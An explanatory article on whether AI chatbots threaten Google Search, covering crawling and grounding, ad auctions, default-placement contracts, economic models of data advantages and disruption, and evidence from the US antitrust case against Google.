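# Google Search and the Challenge from AI Chatbots

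## How search engines and chatbots answer questions and earn money

Google Search is the web search engine of the American company Google. A search engine takes a few words from a user, searches a stored copy of the web, and returns ranked links. Google has handled about nine in ten web searches for more than a decade, and advertisements on its results pages bring in the largest part of the company's revenue. In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers users in conversation. It is built on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. Many people now ask ChatGPT, or competitors such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's own Gemini, questions they would once have typed into Google. How much this threatens Google depends a good deal on which questions move to chatbots, because only some of them earned Google money.

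### From a web page to a click

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Google's documentation for website owners divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. In crawling, an automated program called Googlebot discovers web pages and downloads their text, images and video. Indexing software then analyses each page to determine its subject, chooses a main version among near-identical copies, and stores the results in a database called the index. Like the index at the back of a book, it lets the engine find the right pages for a word without reading everything again. Serving begins when a query arrives. The engine finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by estimated relevance, taking some account of the user's location and device. Google accepts no payment for crawling, indexing or ranking pages, and it adds advertisements to the results through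 a separate process.

The user sees a results page, traditionally ten blue links with a short extract under each, then skims the extracts and clicks a link. The resulting visit to a publisher's website is called a referral. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that publishers tolerated and even encouraged the copying of their pages into search indexes because the engines sent them this traffic.

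The click also leaves a record of the query and the result the user chose. If someone clicks the top link, comes back within three seconds and tries the fourth, that is a small hint that the fourth should have ranked higher. Search engines collect this data in bulk and use it to improve their rankings, so an engine with more users has more data to work with.

### Kinds of query

People use search engines for different purposes. They enter navigational queries, such as "facebook login", to reach a site they already have in mind. They enter informational queries, such as "why do leaves turn red", to learn something. People who enter commercial queries, such as "waterproof running shoes", may be about to buy. Navigational queries make up nearly 12% of all Google queries and include the five most frequent ones, according to *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), the US District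 Court for the District of Columbia's ruling on remedies after it found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

A query with any of these purposes can also be long-tail or fresh. A long-tail query, such as "glovebox hinge for a 1987 Volvo 240 estate", is one that people rarely or never repeat. Together these queries are numerous, but a search engine has few past clicks to guide it on any one of them. A fresh query, such as "who won the match last night", needs information that is only hours or days old.

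### How a chatbot answers

A chatbot that works from training alone does not consult web pages when it answers. Its developer has already trained a language model on very large amounts of text, mostly from public web pages, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicted the next token (a short word or a fragment of one) well. A later round of training, on material selected for the purpose, enables the model to answer questions or write code. The District Court used the example of a user who asks when Abraham Lincoln was born. The model produces "1809" because its training makes that the most probable continuation.

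This works well for facts that appear often in the training text but less well for obscure ones, because the model does not store the text intact and can lose details. A model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A model with a cutoff of October 2024 has no information about an event in 2025, and retraining takes weeks or months. In either case, the model may still generate a plausible but false answer, called a hallucination.

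The usual remedy is grounding, which means giving the model retrieved documents so that it bases its answer on them as well as on its training. For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether a certain museum opens on Mondays.

1. The chatbot's software determines that the question calls for current information.
2. The model turns the question into one or more short search queries.
3. A search engine runs those queries against its index and returns pages or extracts.
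4. The software adds that text to the model's input, next to the user's question.
5. The model generates an answer from the combined text, usually with links to the pages.

Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, grounds its answers in results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Perplexity, an American start-up, built its whole product around grounding. Such systems are called AI search. Grounding makes answers more accurate and current, but faults in the search results carry over into the answers. A Microsoft witness told the District Court that AI products treat search results as fact, so poor results lead to poor answers.

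A grounded chatbot therefore needs access to a search index. Microsoft has its own. OpenAI asked Google for a partnership, but Google declined. OpenAI then started building its own index because of problems with the quality of other suppliers' results. Google grounds its Gemini models with an internal system called FastSearch, which is faster than an ordinary Google search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are of somewhat lower quality. Outside companies can buy grounding on Google's results through its cloud business, but they receive information drawn from the results, not the ranked list.

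When someone asks a chatbot a question instead of typing it into Google, the chatbot may still run a search, possibly even on Google's index, but nobody looks at a results page. The user gets one composed answer rather than opening and comparing several pages, so the search engine may have no click to record and the publisher may get no visit.

### Who pays for the answers

Google Search is free to users and paid for by advertisers, who spend mainly on commercial queries. Suppose that one in fifty people who click a shoe shop's advertisement buys a pair, and that the shop makes $60 on each sale before advertising costs. Each click is then worth an average of $1.20 ($60 ÷ 50), so the shop can bid up to that amount. Someone who asks why leaves turn red isn't looking to buy anything in particular, so hardly any advertisers bid to appear beside the answer.

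Google sells these places by auction, and it holds a new one each time a query attracts bidders. An advertiser names the searches it wants and the most it will pay for a click. Google does not simply put the highest bid first, because an advertisement that nobody clicks earns nothing. In simplified form, it multiplies each bid by the estimated chance of a click:

score = bid per click × predicted click rate

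If shop A bids $1.20 with a predicted click rate of 5%, its score is 0.060. Shop B bids $1.50 with a predicted click rate of 3%, so it scores 0.045 and A takes the top place. A pays only when someone clicks, and then only the amount needed to stay ahead of B, which is 0.045 ÷ 0.05, or $0.90. The real formula also includes other factors, such as the relevance of the advertisement and the quality of the page it links to. Google sets the auction rules, and the District Court ordered it to disclose material changes to them so that it could not raise prices by adjusting them in secret.

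Google shares part of its advertising revenue with companies that put its search engine in front of users, for example by making it the default. A browser or phone uses the default search engine unless its owner changes the setting. Under a revenue-share contract, Google pays a browser developer, phone maker or mobile network a percentage of the advertising revenue from searches that start in the places the contract specifies. If the percentage were 20, a search that earned Google $1 would earn the phone maker 20 cents. The partner therefore earns more when its customers search more, and it would earn less if it switched the default to a competitor that made less money per search, even at the same percentage.

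Under Google's April 2025 contract with Samsung, the agreed places include a Google search box on the phone's home screen and Google's Chrome browser in the row of icons at the bottom. Samsung can decide device by device whether to meet the conditions for payment. Since the 2025 ruling, such contracts cannot make payment depend on keeping Google in place for more than a year.

Google has extended the same method to chatbots. Under a separate agreement, it pays Samsung to install the Gemini app and make Gemini the assistant that opens when the owner holds down the side button. Samsung receives fixed sums, a payment for each activated device, and a share of what Gemini earns from subscriptions and advertising.

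Chatbot companies started by charging customers rather than selling advertisements. OpenAI offers a free version of ChatGPT, charges subscribers for access to more advanced models, and charges other firms to use its models in their software. Perplexity also sells subscriptions, and by 2025 it earned some revenue from advertisements below its answers. Gemini carried no advertisements when the court held its hearing in spring 2025. Sissie Hsiao, a Google executive, testified there that the company wanted to steer commercial questions from Gemini back to Google Search, where it could sell advertisements.

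### How the products converged

When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it answered only from its training data, so people still needed search engines for recent information. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in early 2023 and later renamed it Gemini. In 2024 Google added AI Overviews to its results page. These are short summaries that a language model writes from the search results, and they appear above the links. Google shows them only when its systems estimate that a summary would be reliable and would improve the page.

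OpenAI did the reverse and added search to its chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), dated 31 October, listed sports scores, news and stock quotes as things people had previously needed a search engine for. Engadget's *ChatGPT Search no longer requires an OpenAI account to use* (2025) reports that paying subscribers got the feature first. It reached all logged-in users on 16 December 2024 and people without an account on 5 February 2025.

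Google next introduced AI Mode, a conversational form of search that lets users ask follow-up questions. PPC Land's *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026) reports that Google began testing it with some paying subscribers in March 2025, released it to all users in the United States on 20 May, and expanded it to more than 40 countries in October. On 19 May 2026 Google redesigned the search box. According to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, the new box expands to fit long questions and accepts images, files and video, and users can go straight from an AI Overview into a conversation in AI Mode. Google said that more than one billion people used AI Mode each month. By then each company offered many of the features that had distinguished the other.

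### Four meanings of displacement

People who argue about whether chatbots are displacing Google often mean different things by "displacing". The simplest meaning is that people make fewer Google searches. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, told the District Court in 2025 that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and suggested chatbots as the cause. Yet total Google searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since AI Overviews arrived, and Google reported an all-time high for the first quarter of 2026. Both can be true because Safari is only one browser. The record high is also hard to interpret because Google gave no absolute number and did not separate AI Mode from conventional search (ordinary queries for ranked links). If each follow-up question in a conversation counts as a query, the total can grow even if people don't bring more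 needs to Google.

Google could also lose share while its searches increase. If people sent 100 queries a day to Google and none to chatbots, and a few years later sent 105 to Google and 45 to chatbots, Google's volume would have risen 5% while its share of all the queries fell from 100% to 70%. It is hard to decide which chatbot requests to include in the total. Many are for computer code, images or companionship, which search engines never supplied, and counting them all would exaggerate Google's loss.

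Search queries differ greatly in how much revenue they earn. Google could lose many informational queries with little effect on its revenue, but losing a much smaller number of commercial ones would hurt it. In 2025 the District Court found that chatbots had not yet taken commercial queries from search engines. Witnesses from Google and Apple expected chatbots to handle more commercial queries, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, testified that there is no fundamental difference between these queries and others.

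Finally, Google may no longer be the first place people ask. Someone who starts with ChatGPT and turns to Google only to check a claim or reach a shop's website still makes searches and may still click on advertisements, but Google gets only the searches that remain after the chatbot has answered. Nate Elliott, an analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* (2026), thinks Google wins if it can persuade people that they don't need to go elsewhere for AI answers. If he is right, conventional search could shrink a great deal without much harm to the company, provided that the people who leave it move to AI Mode or Gemini and Google finds a way to earn as much from them there.

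## Economic theory of data advantages and displacement by new technology

Economic theory gives conflicting predictions about whether a company in Google's position will keep its lead. Google's users generate data that improve its product, so its lead should last. But Google also earns so much from its existing product that it may be slow to replace it with a better one, which gives a newcomer an opening. Economists have developed both ideas in detail, and much of the disagreement depends on a few assumptions.

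### The feedback loop

Google's advantage from data works as a loop:

1. People type queries and click on results, and Google records both.
2. Google uses the records to improve its rankings.
3. Better results bring in new users and more queries from existing ones.
4. A larger audience attracts more advertisers, and more bidders in each auction push up the price of a click.
5. Google spends part of the revenue on default placements, which bring in more users, and the loop starts again.

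In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Hagiu and Wright use the term "data-enabled learning" for the cycle in which data improves a product, which leads to more use and more data. They find it in products from Netflix to driverless cars. The steps about money are specific to businesses like Google's and would work even if data had no value. A company that earns more per search can outbid its competitors to be the default search engine even if its results are no better, so a lasting lead does not prove that data caused it.

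Data-enabled learning protects a company only if data make a large difference to something customers care about. Hagiu and Wright point out that people choose a television mainly for its picture, so a manufacturer gains little from knowing what its customers watch. The product must also keep improving with use for a long time. A smart thermostat learns a household's habits quickly, and Nest, which made the first one, now has strong competitors.

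For a data advantage to last, competitors must also lack another way to learn the same things. Speech-recognition software once had to adapt to each user's voice. Then developers trained new systems on existing databases of speech, and many companies could offer software that worked for new users without this step. The same could happen in search. Language models are trained mostly on public web text rather than records of clicks, so OpenAI could build a product that answers questions without first operating a search engine.

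Search engines keep benefiting from more data past the point where thermostats do, because of long-tail queries. A modest number of clicks may be enough to identify the best result for "facebook login", but an engine needs enormous traffic before it receives a query that three people type in a year. Old clicks lose value as the web changes, which limits the advantage of a stockpile, but an engine with more traffic today still receives new queries sooner.

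### What the formal models assume

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price for the same consumers, period after period. A product's value to a consumer is its basic quality plus a learned part, which grows with the number of customers the firm has already served until it reaches a maximum. Consumers know everything relevant, and in each period they all choose the firm with the better offer. Under these assumptions the entrant wins if:

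entrant's basic quality − incumbent's basic quality ≥ incumbent's learning value − entrant's learning value

A firm's learning value is a weighted average of its learned quality now and in all later periods, assuming it keeps winning. Later periods count for less. A firm that wins once learns more from its customers and so keeps winning.

An entrant with less data can still win if it has more to learn. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two products have equal basic quality and that learning adds 10 points to the incumbent's, with no further gains to come. Learning adds only 4 points to the entrant's product now, but would add 15 from the next period on. If each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, the entrant's weighted average is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 15, or 13.9, compared with 10 for the incumbent. The entrant sells its product below cost while it is worse, to attract users,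 and recovers the money later.

Web search is free, which changes the result. If both prices are fixed at zero and people learn nothing by staying loyal, they simply compare 10 points with 4 and choose the incumbent, so the product that would have been better in the long run never gets started. An entrant then needs a substitute for a price cut, such as giving away a service that is expensive to run.

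Hagiu and Wright also show how a free search engine can have a network effect, meaning that each person prefers the product they expect others to use. This happens if the engine learns both from all its users and from each user's own history. Someone who expects to keep using an engine as it adapts to them will want one that other people's queries will also improve. They argue that Google probably benefits from this, even though it costs nothing to switch to Bing.

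Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a harsher conclusion from different assumptions. Their two firms do not compete on price. Each earns revenue in proportion to its share of users, much as a search engine with advertisements does, and the firms take turns investing in quality. To improve its quality by an amount x, a firm pays:

cost = γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

Here D is the firm's share of users in the previous period, γ is the general difficulty of innovation, and α is the importance of user data. In one of their illustrations, γ is 1 and α is 0.4. With those values, an improvement of 0.1 costs 0.009 for a firm with 90% of users and 0.041 for a firm with 10%, more than four times as much.

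Small differences therefore grow. From almost any starting point the market eventually tips, meaning one firm takes all the users, at least in every period when it invests, and the other never recovers. Innovation then nearly stops, because the loser can't recoup the cost of catching up and the winner has little reason to improve.

Prüfer and Schottmüller also ask how big "the next big thing" would have to be to unseat the winner. An entrant with no data but the same technology must take more than half the market immediately after launch. An entrant can start from a smaller share if its innovation costs are substantially lower. Some firms with better technology will fail to unseat the winner, and others won't try.

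This result depends on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if there were one, the leader would slow down near it and the follower would catch up. Quality decay also works against tipping, because the better product has more quality to lose. With the values above, their proof still holds if a product keeps more than about 90.5% of its quality from one period to the next without new investment.

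The models also have different implications for whether the leader should have to share its data. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing gives both firms the same costs, which removes the cause of tipping. Hagiu and Wright find that sharing can leave consumers worse off, because an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to attract customers with low prices in the meantime.

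All of this is theory, and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) objects that there is little empirical evidence for data network effects.

### A data lead against a better method

A large data lead can still be vulnerable. Suppose, for example, that a search engine's quality is 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the number of queries it has handled. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds 10 points, so the ten-millionth query adds far less than the tenth. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) includes the logarithm among four flattening curves for estimating how a machine-learning system's performance grows with its data.

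Suppose a search engine's score rises by 10 points each time the number of queries it has handled grows tenfold. An incumbent that has handled 900 million queries scores 89.5, and an entrant that has handled 100 million scores 80 (real volumes are far larger), so the incumbent leads by about 9.5 points. If both then handle ten times as many queries, each gains 10 points and the lead stays the same. Diminishing returns alone don't close the gap, but a ceiling on scores would. If no engine could score above 85, the incumbent would lead by 5 points at first, and both would score 85 after the tenfold growth.

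Now suppose the entrant finds a new method, such as a written answer instead of links, that is worth 12 points to users. Its score rises to 92, and it overtakes the incumbent even though the incumbent has lost none of its data. To stay ahead on data alone, the incumbent would need almost 16 times as many queries as the entrant, instead of nine.

The entrant's lead lasts only until the incumbent copies the method. Both then have the extra 12 points, and the incumbent regains its 9.5-point lead. That lead can grow if the new method also learns from use. For example, the method might gain another 5 points with every tenfold increase in the conversations it has handled. An incumbent that offers it to all its users may soon have handled nine times as many conversations as the entrant, which would add 4.8 points and bring its lead to 14.3.

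If the incumbent waits, the same learning helps the entrant. If the entrant has nine times as many conversations as the incumbent, the incumbent leads by only 4.8 points after copying the method. If the entrant has more than 81 times as many, it stays ahead even then.

These calculations assume that old query data keep their value under the new method. They partly do, because a chatbot that grounds its answers in search results benefits from better results. Data from one product can also help a quite different one. Google's search engine had already received a huge number of geographical queries when Google Maps launched, which Prüfer and Schottmüller argue gave Maps an advantage over other map makers. Hovenkamp, in the *Network Law Review*, describes similar spillovers among a company's AI products.

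### Why an incumbent may hold back

An incumbent that can copy a new method may still not want to. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. If a major invention brings in profits of 100, the outside inventor gains all 100, but a monopolist that already earns 60 gains only 40 because the new profits replace the old ones. Economists call this the replacement effect, a name that Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, credits to Jean Tirole.

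The effect is stronger if the new product earns less than the old one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Google makes a profit of $50 on 1,000 questions when it shows a page of links and advertisements. A written answer costs more to produce and leaves less room for advertisements, so the profit on the same questions falls to $30. If users have no alternative to Google, it loses $20 by introducing written answers. A start-up has no existing search profit to lose, so it gains the full $30.

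Once the start-up launches, Google has to consider the users it might lose. It earns $25 if it keeps the old page and half of them leave, but $30 if it introduces the answer and everyone stays. With these figures, Google should introduce the answer if it expects more than 40% of its users to leave otherwise.

That is a high threshold, but Google can lower it by choosing which questions to answer. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 questions are informational and bring in $5 in total, while the other 200 are commercial and bring in $45. If Google writes answers only to the informational ones and earns nothing from them, it still earns $45. This beats keeping the old page if more than 10% of users would otherwise ask all their questions elsewhere.

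Arrow's argument was about a monopolist that is safe from entry. He considered a temporary monopoly that innovative newcomers could challenge to be closer to competition. Shapiro likewise expects little innovation from a firm that will keep its sales whether or not it innovates, and more from one that could lose them.

Another exception applies to new products, as opposed to cheaper ways of making old ones. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can gain more from a new product than a newcomer can. The newcomer's product has to compete with the old one, whereas a monopolist selling both can set the two prices together. Google has a similar option when it steers shoppers from Gemini back to a results page.

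Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998. Established firms adopted new technology later than entrants did, although they had lower costs and good reason to adopt it first. The replacement effect, a firm's reluctance to take sales from its own older products, explained at least 51% of the difference in timing. Google can change a web page much faster than a manufacturer can change a disk drive, so an established firm's delay could be far shorter in search.

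Competition may also reduce what a written answer earns. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides, for each question, whether to include advertisements in its answer. Advertisements bring in money immediately but make the user less likely to return, while answers without them build a habit that may lead to a paid subscription. The company does best to include advertisements only when they earn more than the long-run value of leaving them out.

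In this model, competition favours answers without advertisements, because users annoyed by advertisements can easily switch to a rival. The competition that pushes Google to introduce written answers can therefore make them less profitable in the short run. If the $30 in the example fell to $20, Google would do better to keep the old page unless it expected to lose more than 60% of its users.

### Disruption and where search fits it

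Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave the best-known account of how established companies lose to newcomers in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). In this theory, an incumbent keeps improving its product for its most demanding and profitable customers until it offers more than ordinary customers need. A newcomer starts with a simpler product for people the incumbent neglects, then improves it enough to win over the incumbent's main customers.

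*What is disruptive innovation* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) restricts the term to newcomers that start either at the low end of an existing market or in a new market of people who did not buy the product before. For example, Xerox sold expensive photocopiers to large corporations, while school librarians used carbon paper. In the late 1970s, other companies introduced cheap personal copiers for such small customers and gradually took a large part of Xerox's market. Uber does not qualify because it did not start in either of these places.

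In this account, the incumbent usually could respond. According to Stratechery's *Beyond Disruption*, a well-managed company systematically weeds out projects that would lower its profits, so a cheaper product tends to lose out when budgets are set. This is similar to Arrow's replacement effect, but it results from a company's routines as well as its profit calculations.

Chatbots fit parts of the theory. At its launch, ChatGPT was worse than a search engine for recent events, but it could do things no search engine offered, such as writing computer code. This resembles entry through a new market. Informational questions earn Google little, so they look something like the low end of the existing search market.

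The fit is poor in other respects. Google Search is free, so nobody is priced out of it and no newcomer can undercut it. Most people who tried ChatGPT could already use Google. It is also hard to see how Google had given them more than they needed, because someone who asks whether a museum is open on Monday has no use for a less accurate answer.

Christensen's theory also suggests that Google would give up informational questions with little resistance and concentrate on shopping. Instead, Google soon responded with Bard and then with AI Overviews. Scholars can still argue over whether such a case counts as disruptive innovation. Konno (2026) closely read 149 documents on the subject, concluded that important issues remained unresolved, and proposed another definition.

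### Predictions that tell the outcomes apart

These theories allow three outcomes, each of which should produce different evidence. Google's dominance may last because the data loop is strong and chatbots do not replace much of what search does. Competitors may displace Google, or Google may adopt the new technology and keep its users by moving them to a different product.

| What to look at | Lasting dominance | Displacement | Absorption |
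|---|---|---|---|
| People who start using chatbots | Search about as often as before | Search less, eventually for products too | Use conventional search less, but AI Mode or Gemini more |
| Rare queries | Google's results stay better than its competitors' | Competitors match Google without its click data | Google's written answers beat competitors' because of its data |
| Advertising | Stays on the results page | Follows users to other companies | Moves into Google's written answers, perhaps at lower profit |
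| Google's referrals to outside websites | Change little per search | Fall roughly in line with searches | Fall faster than searches |

The last row follows from where people read the answer. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) explains that when an AI Overview satisfies a query, Google can keep the user's attention and sell advertising against it, while the publisher may lose the visit.

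Some familiar figures fit more than one outcome. Total Google searches should rise under either dominance or absorption, and a fall in searches from one browser fits both displacement and absorption. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need to follow the same people across several companies' products.

The type of new user also matters. The American Marketing Association's *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (2021) distinguishes switchers, who abandon an old technology, from dual users, who keep both, and leapfroggers, who go straight to the new one. A large number of switchers to ChatGPT would indicate displacement, while a large number of dual users would indicate coexistence. Leapfroggers are easy to miss because the browsing records of, for example, a student who has always asked ChatGPT first would show no drop in Google searches.

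If the replacement effect makes Google slow to respond, absorption will look like displacement for the first few years. How much the delay hurts Google depends on whether chatbots have a data loop of their own. If they have one as strong as Prüfer and Schottmüller suppose, the most popular chatbot should steadily pull ahead of the others in quality. If several chatbots with very different numbers of users stay about equally good, the loop is weak and Google loses little by starting late.

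## Court evidence on Google's data advantage

Much of the public evidence on how much more data Google has than its competitors, and how much the difference matters, comes from a lawsuit. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids a company to keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors. Another 38 states filed a related suit two months later. Judge Amit Mehta tried the two cases together over nine weeks in autumn 2023. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), dated 5 August, he ruled that Google was a monopolist and had broken the law to remain one. He reviewed the evidence on data again in his September 2025 ruling on remedies.

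Mehta found that Google had monopoly power over general search engines, which answer queries on any subject, and over the text advertisements on their results pages. He rejected the claim that it had monopoly power over all search advertising. A company may lawfully hold a monopoly won with a better product, so the case depended on the contracts that made Google the default search engine.

### How the contracts steered queries

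The companies that received a share of Google's advertising revenue made Google the default and agreed not to preload any other general search engine. In 2021 Google paid them more than $26 billion, nearly four times all of its other search-specific costs combined.

About half of all US queries went through the search boxes and browsers that these contracts covered. Another 20% went through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves. Google is the default there too, but the plaintiffs did not claim that this was illegal. Defaults therefore brought Google about 70% of US queries at the time of the first trial. Google handled nearly 90% in total, so roughly a fifth of all queries must have reached it some other way, such as when people opened Google's website in a browser with a different default.

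Defaults work because most people search out of habit. Many don't know that their browser has a default search engine, and small obstacles, such as an extra settings screen, discourage many who try to change it. The District Court found that the effect was stronger on phones than on computers. Google estimated that 54% of its search revenue in 2017 came through default placements. It would have lost less than that without them, because some users would have switched back to Google.

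The contracts also gave other companies less reason to build a search engine. In late 2020 Google estimated that Apple would have to spend about $20 billion to reproduce the computing infrastructure behind Google Search. A competitive engine with half that infrastructure would cost $10 billion to start and $4 billion a year to run. Apple would also have to spend $7 billion a year on engineering and product management, even if it kept those costs to a third of Google's. Microsoft had invested nearly $100 billion in search over two decades, yet Bing's share of US queries had never risen above 12%.

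Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive, tried to enter the search market on a smaller scale with Neeva, a subscription search engine without ads. Neeva began by licensing Bing's results, and by 2022 it answered about 60% of queries with its own systems. It closed in May 2023. Mehta concluded that a company with no efficient way to reach users has little reason to risk so much money, even though a successful search engine is very profitable.

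### The size of the gap

Google already handled 80% of US queries in 2009. The District Court accepted these figures for 2020:

| Search engine | All US queries | US queries on mobile devices |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 89.2% | 94.9% |
| Bing | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Yahoo | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| DuckDuckGo | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Others | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, get most of their results from Bing, so there were even fewer independent competitors than the table suggests.

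The court also found that people entered nine times as many queries on Google as on all its competitors combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. One of Google's main ranking systems, Navboost, uses 13 months of click-and-query data (records of what people searched for and which results they chose). Bing would need more than 17.5 years to collect as much.

These comparisons mostly restate the market shares rather than provide separate evidence. Google's 89.2% is about 16.2 times Bing's 5.5%, and 13 months multiplied by 16.2 is 211 months, or a little over 17.5 years. The comparisons establish that Google has far more data, but not how much better its results are because of it.

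Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the Department of Justice, analysed 3.7 million distinct phrases that people had searched for on Google, Bing or both during one week. Of these, 93% were searched for only on Google, 4.8% only on Bing, and about 2% on both.

The analysis counted each phrase once, however many people typed it, so "Facebook login" had the same weight as a phrase that one person entered. The result therefore shows how much more varied Google's queries are, not that Bing lacked data on 93% of searches. It also shows how many phrases are rare. Bing received about 7% of the phrases in total, and Google did not receive roughly two-thirds of those that week. Over 13 months Google would presumably have received many more of them, but even the largest search engine regularly receives queries for which it has no past clicks.

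### How Google uses the data

Google uses records of searches at every stage, starting with the choice of pages to download. It crawls trillions of pages and cannot return to them all every day. Signals such as a page's popularity help it decide how often to revisit each one, and past queries help it choose which pages to keep in the index. A page missing from the index will rarely appear in the results, however good the ranking is.

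Navboost, which Google uses for ranking, is in effect a large table of queries and the results people clicked on. A broader system called Glue adds data on how they used maps, images and other features on the page, including how long they hovered over something. If thousands of people have entered the same query, Google can look up what satisfied them.

A table of past clicks is less useful for a query that nobody has entered before. Google therefore also uses RankEmbed, a machine-learning model that can match a query to a page with a similar meaning even if they share few words. Google trains it on a sample of 70 days of search records and on scores from paid human raters. RankEmbed needed only a hundredth of the data used to train earlier ranking models, yet it produced better results, particularly for rare queries.

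Google's engineers had thus found a way to get more from much less data. A competitor with a good enough model might do the same. But it would still need some click data and would have to keep replacing it, because Google retrains RankEmbed to keep up with changes in the world.

More search traffic also lets Google test changes faster. Suppose an engineer needs 100,000 searches of a certain type to tell whether a new feature helps. If Google receives 16 times as many such searches as Bing, a test that takes Bing 16 days takes Google one. Over several years, the engine with more traffic can test many more ideas.

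Some important parts of Google Search depend much less on clicks. PageRank, the early invention that set Google apart from its competitors, scores a page by the links to it. The Knowledge Graph, a database of about five billion people, places and things, draws mainly on web pages and outside suppliers. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, testified that click-and-query data play no particularly meaningful role in building the Knowledge Graph. Google's popularity still helps indirectly, since a restaurant has more reason to send its opening hours to the search engine that most of its customers use.

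### Rare, local and fresh queries

The gap in data matters most for queries that smaller engines rarely see. According to a Google document from the trial, rare (long-tail) queries made up about a third of all searches but 90% of distinct queries. An engine that handled only popular queries well would therefore serve users poorly in about a third of searches.

Local queries are often rare because the right answer depends on where the user is. The best answer to "restaurants near me" can change within a short walk, unlike the answer to "president of the United States", so even a common phrase can amount to thousands of different searches.

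Fresh queries are difficult because old clicks may not show what people want now. Someone who searches for "us open" in June probably wants the golf tournament, but in September the same words probably refer to tennis. A search engine with many users receives enough new clicks to detect the change quickly.

A Microsoft witness said that Bing struggles with all these queries, partly because it sees them infrequently. Gabriel Weinberg, DuckDuckGo's chief executive, said that most of the queries his company receives are relatively new to it, and that people leave for Google because of long-tail searches. Both companies stood to gain from an order that made Google share its data. But Apple, which earns money from Google's searches, also found in a 2021 study that Google's results were more relevant than Bing's in all but one of the places where Apple's users search. Google's lead was especially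 large on long-tail queries.

Bing does better on desktop computers, where Mehta found that its quality was comparable to Google's. It has more users there because it is the default in the browser that comes with Windows. Google still had 84% of desktop queries, so a search engine can evidently come close to Google's quality with a small fraction of its data, at least for the mix of queries people make on a computer. Competing is harder on phones, where Bing had 1.3% of queries and people more often want something nearby.

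### Raising advertising prices without losing customers

Google's position also showed in its advertising prices. It could adjust text ad auctions with settings its employees called "pricing knobs", and it often used them to raise prices by 5% to 15% at a time, increases small enough for advertisers to mistake for normal auction fluctuations. If the price of a 90-cent click rises by 10% three times, the click costs almost $1.20, which is all the shoe shop in the earlier example expected to earn from it.

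Google admitted that it made these adjustments without considering the prices of Bing or other competitors. It sometimes used them to meet revenue targets. Its surveys found that advertisers noticed the higher prices but did not realise that Google had caused them, and few left. The quality of what they bought also fell in some respects. Israel's trial slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote the 2024 finding that advertisers received less information about the searches that triggered their ads. Advertisers also lost the ability to opt out of keyword matching, which shows an ad on searches related to the ones they chose.

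Google's annual revenue from search advertising grew from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021. Price rises explain only part of this growth, since the number of searches also grew quickly. The pricing evidence is strong because Google set its prices without considering what Bing charged, which it could not have done if it had expected advertisers to leave.

This is evidence of market power, which could come from defaults, data or a better product. Google might lose that power if its users went elsewhere. Mark Israel, an economist who testified for Google, argued that advertisers follow users, and the court agreed. Advertisers gave about 90% of their spending to Google and 10% to Bing, almost exactly in line with the two companies' shares of searches. The developer of a chatbot that attracted many shoppers could therefore expect advertisers to follow, even if it started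 with no advertising data.

### Google's defence

Google had a good case that its success was not all due to the contracts. Mehta agreed that it had hired thousands of skilled engineers, innovated consistently and built the best search engine in the industry. Google had also overcome a large lead as a newcomer. Yahoo already had hundreds of millions of users in 1998, the year Google was founded, but by 2009 it had stopped producing its own search results.

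Mehta accepted evidence that data has diminishing returns, but found that nobody had established where the benefit starts to level off. He added that data keeps some value even after that point. Google stored very large amounts of data because it considered the benefit greater than the expense. Diminishing returns also strengthen the case that small competitors suffer from a lack of data, since they would learn the most from each additional query.

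In the remedies case, Google also argued that the court had to measure how much of its data and revenue came from the illegal contracts before treating either as a benefit of breaking the law. It is reasonable to ask how much, because many phone makers would still have chosen Google without the contracts, and many users would have switched to Google if their phone makers had chosen another search engine.

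The District Court replied that no earlier case required such precision. If plaintiffs had to prove that a benefit came entirely or mostly from illegal conduct, a monopolist could keep the benefit just by pointing to some lawful reason for its success. Mehta found it enough that the contracts had "directly and significantly contributed" to Google's lead in data.

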